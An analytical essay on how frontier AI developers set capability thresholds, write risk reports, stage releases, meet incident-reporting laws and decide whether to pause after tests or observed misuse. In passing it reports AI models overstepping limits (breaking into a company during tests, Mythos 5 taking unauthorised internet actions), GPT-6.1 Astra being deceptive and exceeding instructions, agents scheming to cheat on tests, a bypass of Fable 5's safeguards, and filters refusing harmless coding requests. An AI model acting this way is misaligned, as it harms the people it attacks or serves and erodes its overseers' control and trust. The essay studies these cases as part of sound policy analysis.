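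Anthropic did not publish figures for these costs, so outsiders cannot calculate its break-even probability. That probability was probably very low, because the restrictions were narrow and the possible harm was enormous. The company could therefore reasonably act without knowing whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in February 2026. Under its framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this model qualified but added the safeguards for High models anyway, which it had never done before for cyber capability.

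"Canary thresholds", which were minimum scores on three tests, triggered the decision. The tests used professional-level hacking exercises, web applications with real flaws, and a cyber range. OpenAI considered high scores on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since none of the tests included a well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, although it left some of the range scenarios unsolved.

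The evidence behind the change was weak in places. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* had placed the previous model below High, and OpenAI later explained that this model was not consistent enough. But OpenAI measured consistency with the web application test, on which the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The two models also did equally well on the hacking exercises.

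Outside testing also suggested more modest capabilities. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex did well on single tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios in one of the company's benchmarks. Irregular called the High rating "a conservative deployment posture", which seems fair. A month later, OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

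If developers act on evidence this weak, people may stop taking the ratings seriously. A policymaker who hears that a model is rated "High" will probably assume that someone has demonstrated the capability. OpenAI handled this fairly well by saying openly that it was treating the model as High without being certain, and by later distinguishing "cannot rule out" from "meets" when it rated Astra.

A precaution may also never end. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. It never announced such a finding, and by July 2026 it had promised in its policy to "maintain or improve" the protections for any model with this capability. But a precaution can become less burdensome without ending, as when Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests.

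The employee's essay raises a harder problem, which it calls the "grey zone". A developer may be unable to show that risks are low long before anyone can make a convincing case that they are high, and may be stuck between the two for years. This is tolerable when the precaution is a filter on biology questions. But people generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next level up. According to the essay, there was no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic.

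### Judging the overall risk

Anthropic responded by making less depend on its thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it said in the Mythos Preview card that it would put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on the overall level of risk. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models, some internal ones, and their safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

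The policy also separates what Anthropic promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry recommendations are still close to a precautionary rule, since they call for developers to make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting them on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances.

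In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risks from known chemical and biological weapons and from sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

The strongest reason for the change is that fixed thresholds can distort the evidence. The essay describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that models lacked the capabilities at the higher thresholds, because the old policy would otherwise have required the company to slow down or pause. Its author did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Still, testers are more likely to report a model's abilities honestly if doing so doesn't trigger a slowdown or pause.

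Another advantage is that less depends on an uncertain judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February, just before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its lower threshold for automated research was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. It still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required something similar.

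Many people disliked the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that its basic principle was flexibility and that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. A rating such as "very low but not negligible" can cover a lot, and outsiders can't use it to predict what would make Anthropic stop.

But the written thresholds were not very rigid either. The revised threshold for novel weapons, which is harder to reach, took effect on 26 May 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and judged that the model had not reached it. A company that writes its own thresholds can move them, so giving them up is a smaller loss than it seems.

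Anthropic has replaced its old promises with some checks. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the Risk Report. Outside review is mandatory if the trust requests it, or if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated research. According to the essay, nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good. It expresses the hope that outsiders will compare them and embarrass companies that write poor ones. That may work, but it is a weak check on a company that would lose a great deal of money if it found a high risk.

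A regulator could combine an overall judgement with a numerical limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each leading company may impose, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would impose a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and examines whether it could keep a promise to stay within such a cap.

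The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. A guarantee therefore has to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out, and this assumption makes the rule precautionary again. Gan also finds that stronger evidence about productivity makes the guarantee cheaper for customers, but waiting to collect it leaves the earlier months unprotected.

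### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in this way. The company first launched the online version with no network access, which limited what could go wrong while it learned how people used the product. Users said they understood the risks and wanted more freedom, so OpenAI later let them turn on network access for individual projects and choose which sites the agent could reach. Anthropic took a more cautious version of the same approach with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected partners.

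*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the best argument for accepting late proof. It argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes if a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw the model once someone clearly misuses it, and because small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract attention before anything large does. The two campaigns of 2025 fit this description well. Anthropic found the attackers and closed their accounts, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

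Developers can also repair safeguards quickly. When Anthropic learns of a new way around its biology filters, it aims to strengthen them within days or weeks, depending on how serious the threat is. By comparison, a case of misuse can take months to become public.

The argument depends on the first misuse being small, visible and reversible, and in biology it may be none of these. Once a developer releases an open model, it cannot see the misuse or withdraw the model, so it cannot rely on a staged release to catch misuse early and stop it from spreading.

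A very cautious first stage may also teach the developer little about misuse. Because so few people could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to base its rewards for finding weaknesses and its monitoring of outside threats on its generally available models. The developer can learn a lot about what the model can do from a partner repairing browsers under contract, but little about what criminals would try. Staged release is therefore a sensible addition to precautionary safeguards where the early harm would be limited, but a poor substitute for them where the first serious case could be a disaster.

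### What the law requires after release

Field reports help regulators only if developers share them. Sharing was voluntary for years, but the European Union, California and New York have since adopted reporting laws. All three set the reporting threshold well above ordinary misuse.

| Law | Incidents a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
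| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some thefts of a model or losses of control that cause injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's list | 72 hours |

The EU duty took effect in August 2025 and applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. BISI, a British research institute, said in its analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act would begin on 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

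Misuse by a third party appears to count in the EU. The Act covers incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms, and it makes no exception for malicious use. The 2025 extortion campaign would have been a borderline case. Its victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, but Anthropic did not report that anyone was injured, and data theft is not a listed harm unless it breaches fundamental rights.

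California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also covers misuse, but only catastrophic misuse. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For biological weapons, the model must have given expert-level help. For a cyberattack, it must have acted without meaningful human oversight.

That last condition is odd given Anthropic's finding that several of the most serious break-ins among the 2026 cases came from operations in which a person directed every step. Read literally, California's definition could exclude such an attack however much damage it did. Neither of the 2025 campaigns would have met the definition, since neither caused known harm on that scale and people directed or approved the important steps in both.

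New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, so the Act probably treats misuse similarly. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Reports under these laws are therefore more likely to come after a disaster than before one. The public may also learn little from them, since California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among researchers from many countries, calls for a broader reporting system that generates evidence for research. One modest step would be to require confidential reports of confirmed break-ins and credible attempts to build weapons, before anyone has died or lost a billion dollars.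 Anthropic already investigates such cases and publishes some of them, so the extra cost to a company like it should be small.

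## Whether observed misuse leads developers to pause

Better reporting of misuse would matter most if developers slowed down when they learned of it. So far they have mostly banned the people responsible and carried on. They have shown the most restraint after tests, or after accidents during tests.

"Pause" can refer to several measures, which differ a lot in cost:

- A developer can stop training a model. Only this keeps a more capable model from existing at all.
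- It can withhold a finished model from release, though its own staff may still use it. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but used it heavily for coding and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- It can withdraw a model that people already use.
- It can restrict some users, either by banning them or by giving the strongest abilities only to people it has vetted.

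### What each piece of evidence led to

| Date | Evidence | Response | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2025 | The extortion and espionage campaigns | Anthropic banned accounts and improved detection | Restricted some users |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | The misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report | Anthropic closed accounts | Restricted some users |
| April 2026 | Tests of Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, then launched Fable 5 with safeguards on 9 June | Withheld general release |
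| June 2026 | A report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards | On a government order, Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June | Withdrew released models |
| July 2026 | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and deactivated one model | Paused training |
| August 2026 | Tests of Astra | OpenAI paused some internal work, added protections and released the model on 3 September | Paused some work, delayed release, restricted some users |
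| September 2026 | Alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the planned October release | Withheld release |

There is no sign that the 2025 campaigns delayed a release. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved the classifiers that detect cyber misuse and began building systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier, but it mentioned no delay. It released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, within days of finishing its ten-day investigation, and Opus 4.5 in November, the month it published the report. Two releases in about two months do not look like a pause, though Anthropic could have briefly delayed either one without saying so.

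The Mythos Preview tests had more effect. The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, Fable 5, whose launch Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

The US government forced the only withdrawal in the table, three days after the launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit one. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

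In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that nobody had told it of a bypass that led to a harmful result. It thought applying the same standard to every company would halt essentially all new releases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the directive on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

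The Hugging Face breach led to the clearest pause in training. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the breach.

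In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, but it is hard to say how much of that delay was due to the breach, because the company also cited the early test results for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

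GPT-6.1 Astra failed for a different reason. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). These are failures of alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend. The case is good evidence that a test can stop a release, but it has little to do with proof of a dangerous capability. Customers waited only weeks for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November.

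### Is restraint stronger after tests than after misuse?

At first sight, developers seem to pause after tests but not after observed misuse. Tests of Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra each led a developer to withhold or delay a release. Neither of the 2025 misuse campaigns did, nor, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, did the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report. If the 2026 misuse counts as one case, delays followed all three sets of tests and none of the three cases of misuse. If the type of evidence made no difference, the chance that all three delays would follow tests would be 1 in 20.

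But that count leaves out worrying tests that did not stop a release. For example, developers released Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards after such tests. With these two included, tests led to a delay in three of five cases, and the probability of a result this lopsided arising by chance rises to 10 in 56, or 18%. This figure also assumes that the cases are independent, but they all come from two companies that watch each other closely.

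The comparison also makes misuse look less likely to prompt a pause than it may be. A developer that gets a bad test result can withhold the model without taking anything away from customers. Once someone has misused a released model, the developer would have to withdraw it from people who rely on it. The 2025 campaigns also involved weaker models than the 2026 tests did, and the damage was limited. Nobody has yet seen how a company would respond to a major attack carried out with a model like Mythos.

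Real harm can lead developers to show restraint, as the Hugging Face breach did. That case may differ from criminal misuse because banning a criminal deals with the problem, at least for a while, but there is nobody to ban when a model breaks into a company during the developer's own test. The developer has to change the model or where it runs, and may have to stop work while doing so.

Similar accidents did not have the same effect on Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the three break-ins during tests that the company had found in its records, and a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a UK AI Security Institute test. In mid-August the company said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in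 AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's incidents differed in that its models had been given internet access, in most cases by mistake, and had not escaped from isolation. Still, how a company responds seems to depend on its policies and its confidence in its safeguards as well as on the evidence.

The record weakly supports the general claim that tests lead to more restraint than misuse does. It gives much stronger support to the narrower claim that developers do not need to see misuse before they hold a model back, since one clear case is enough to establish this and the record contains three.

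### Must a pause wait for proof?

The best argument for waiting is that a company that pauses alone may achieve nothing or make things worse. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause alone, adding that careful developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down on its own without help from regulators.

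Suppose four companies each impose a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 3.9%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3.0%. But if losing a careful competitor makes the other three more dangerous, so that each imposes more than about 1.33%, the pause has increased the total risk. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on whether one company's absence would make its rivals at least a third more dangerous. That is conceivable if the pause lasts several years, but hard to believe if it lasts two weeks.

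If a long pause works only when others join, someone has to persuade them, which is hard to do with ambiguous evidence. Anthropic had hoped that reaching one of its own thresholds would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but it was often unsure whether a model had reached the threshold, which made for "a weak external case".

Sceptics can also accept a pause in advance more easily if it depends on proof. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, explained that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off should not object to a promise to halt if such capabilities appear without adequate protections. If they are right, the promise places no burden on them. This reasoning would not apply to a developer that halted without evidence.

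None of this requires the proof to be a crime. Other companies could find a confirmed zero-day at least as convincing as a hacking campaign that only one developer can see in full. Painter, METR's policy director, suggested that developers might need other triggers, such as incident reports, as tests get harder to make. But incident reports can cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks by customers.

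The opposing argument is that proof from misuse comes too late to be useful. Cases have taken roughly two to seven months to become public. If someone had misused Fable 5 in its first week and the case had taken five months to come out, the public would have learned of it in November 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A pause at that point could still stop the next model, but it could not undo the releases in between, and other developers would probably have caught up with Fable 5.

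Building the means to pause also takes time. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A later report, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), described the statement as a request for tools to slow AI if this ever became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that without such groundwork "it will be too late", and companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

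Much of this disagreement goes away once people say which kind of pause they mean. A year-long halt across the whole industry would be very expensive and would need the consent of people who doubt the danger, so it is reasonable to want strong evidence first. Preparing for such a halt requires hardly any evidence, and a short delay at one company requires more than that but less than an industry-wide halt. OpenAI was right to pause some of its work on Astra when it could say only that it could not rule out a capability.

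OpenAI's example also counts against the claim that no company can slow down alone. At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading developers were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary but that none could do it alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down briefly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed this and argued that the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, competition for staff can push a company towards caution, although Freedman also expected market pressure to limit how long such efforts last.

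### The argument from defence

In November 2025, Anthropic itself asked why it should continue to develop and release its models if criminals and spies can misuse them on this scale. It answered that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign.

Software flaws exist whether or not a model finds them, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once users install a fix. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if Anthropic had stopped, attackers would probably have got similar abilities a little later from someone else, and defenders would have lost their head start.

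But the argument supports giving these abilities to defenders, not to everyone. Five months later, Anthropic more or less accepted this. It wrote in the Mythos Preview card that the abilities useful for defence could also help attackers if they were "broadly available", and it gave the model only to selected partners. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

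Restricting access also hinders defenders. Most people who maintain software do not work for a selected partner, and the filters on the public models interfere with their work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for defensive work. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

A deeper problem is that the argument could justify continuing after almost any amount of misuse, because defenders need the model more as attacks get worse. Someone who reasons this way will never treat a hacking campaign as a reason to pause, which may be part of why the 2025 campaigns did not lead to one. For the argument to be a real test, its proponents would have to specify what would show that a model was helping attackers more than defenders, and Anthropic did not do this in its November report.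 The argument is also much weaker in biology, because defenders cannot fix a weakness in every human body within weeks of finding it.

### Warning shots

Some people expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. On this view, misuse observed too late to stop the model involved may still help by making stronger rules possible for later models. The LessWrong post on OpenAI's framework made a similar assumption in predicting that small-scale misuse would attract attention before anything large happened.

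Events in the summer of 2026 fit this view fairly well. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress had to pass it that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to a news article on his office's website. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) said that recent incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all".

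However, most of the incidents that alarmed these legislators were not misuse. The state sponsors were worried about models "going rogue", and listed agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. So even if warning shots do lead governments to act, the most effective ones so far have come from testing and from models acting on their own.

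The 2025 espionage campaign was a fair test of whether misuse has the same effect, and it changed little. Congress held a hearing in December. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" and that government engagement was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". Anthropic had some reason to stress government inaction, because it was explaining why it had dropped a promise, but the lack of federal legislation supports its claim.

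Governments seem able to act on test results without waiting for a visible disaster, and to do so faster than developers would like. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Anthropic had been working with officials on the approach since about late April. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the model's test results contributed to the order. Ten days later, the government ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 because of a reported weakness that, as far as Anthropic knew, had harmed nobody.

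GovAI suggests that a company that paused at great cost to itself would credibly signal that it took the risks seriously, which might have prompted others to act. GovAI thought that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk, while still justifying the release, would not get the same reaction. A developer could therefore pause to persuade governments to support a pause, rather than wait for proof that would persuade them. But GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. It also pointed out that Anthropic's promise to pause had always been conditional, because an escape clause let the company relax its protections in some circumstances if competitors did not match them.

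Relying on warning shots, like relying on staged release, is risky because the first serious incident may not be small.

### A single international project

Some people have proposed that governments stop the race between companies by developing the most advanced AI together in one international project. Such a project might have at most a few thousand vetted users until its members agreed that a model was safe to release. It might never observe misuse among so few vetted users, so if it waited for misuse before pausing, it might never pause.

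Suppose, as before, that one user in a million would attempt a particular misuse. With 5,000 users, there is a 0.5% chance that at least one would. If the project had a 30% chance of noticing, the chance that misuse would trigger its rule would be about 0.15%. Vetting users would lower this further. A year without observed misuse would therefore be almost worthless as evidence. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should still put it at about 20% afterwards.

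Meanwhile the model could be very dangerous. A state might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might break out of a test as OpenAI's models did. The project might also use it to build stronger models, and outsiders would know only if the project told them. Having few users limits the number of victims of ordinary misuse, but it is no reason to think the model is incapable of harm.

On the other hand, a joint project could stop more easily, because it would have no rival at the same level to overtake it and no need to sell a new model every few months. Anthropic has promised that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. A project that included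 every leading developer would have such a lead until someone outside it caught up.

That advantage could be smaller than it looks, because countries outside the project might compete with it and its own members might want the military or economic benefits quickly. Outsiders would also have no competitor's results to compare with the project's. Even if the project were under less pressure to release a model, it might be under just as much pressure to train the next one.

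A joint project would therefore need a rule for pausing that does not depend on users. It could pause when tests fail to rule out a capability, when outside inspectors find weak security, or when its own monitoring detects something alarming. OpenAI already has a small-scale version of the monitoring rule. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity without waiting to learn whether it would have caused harm.
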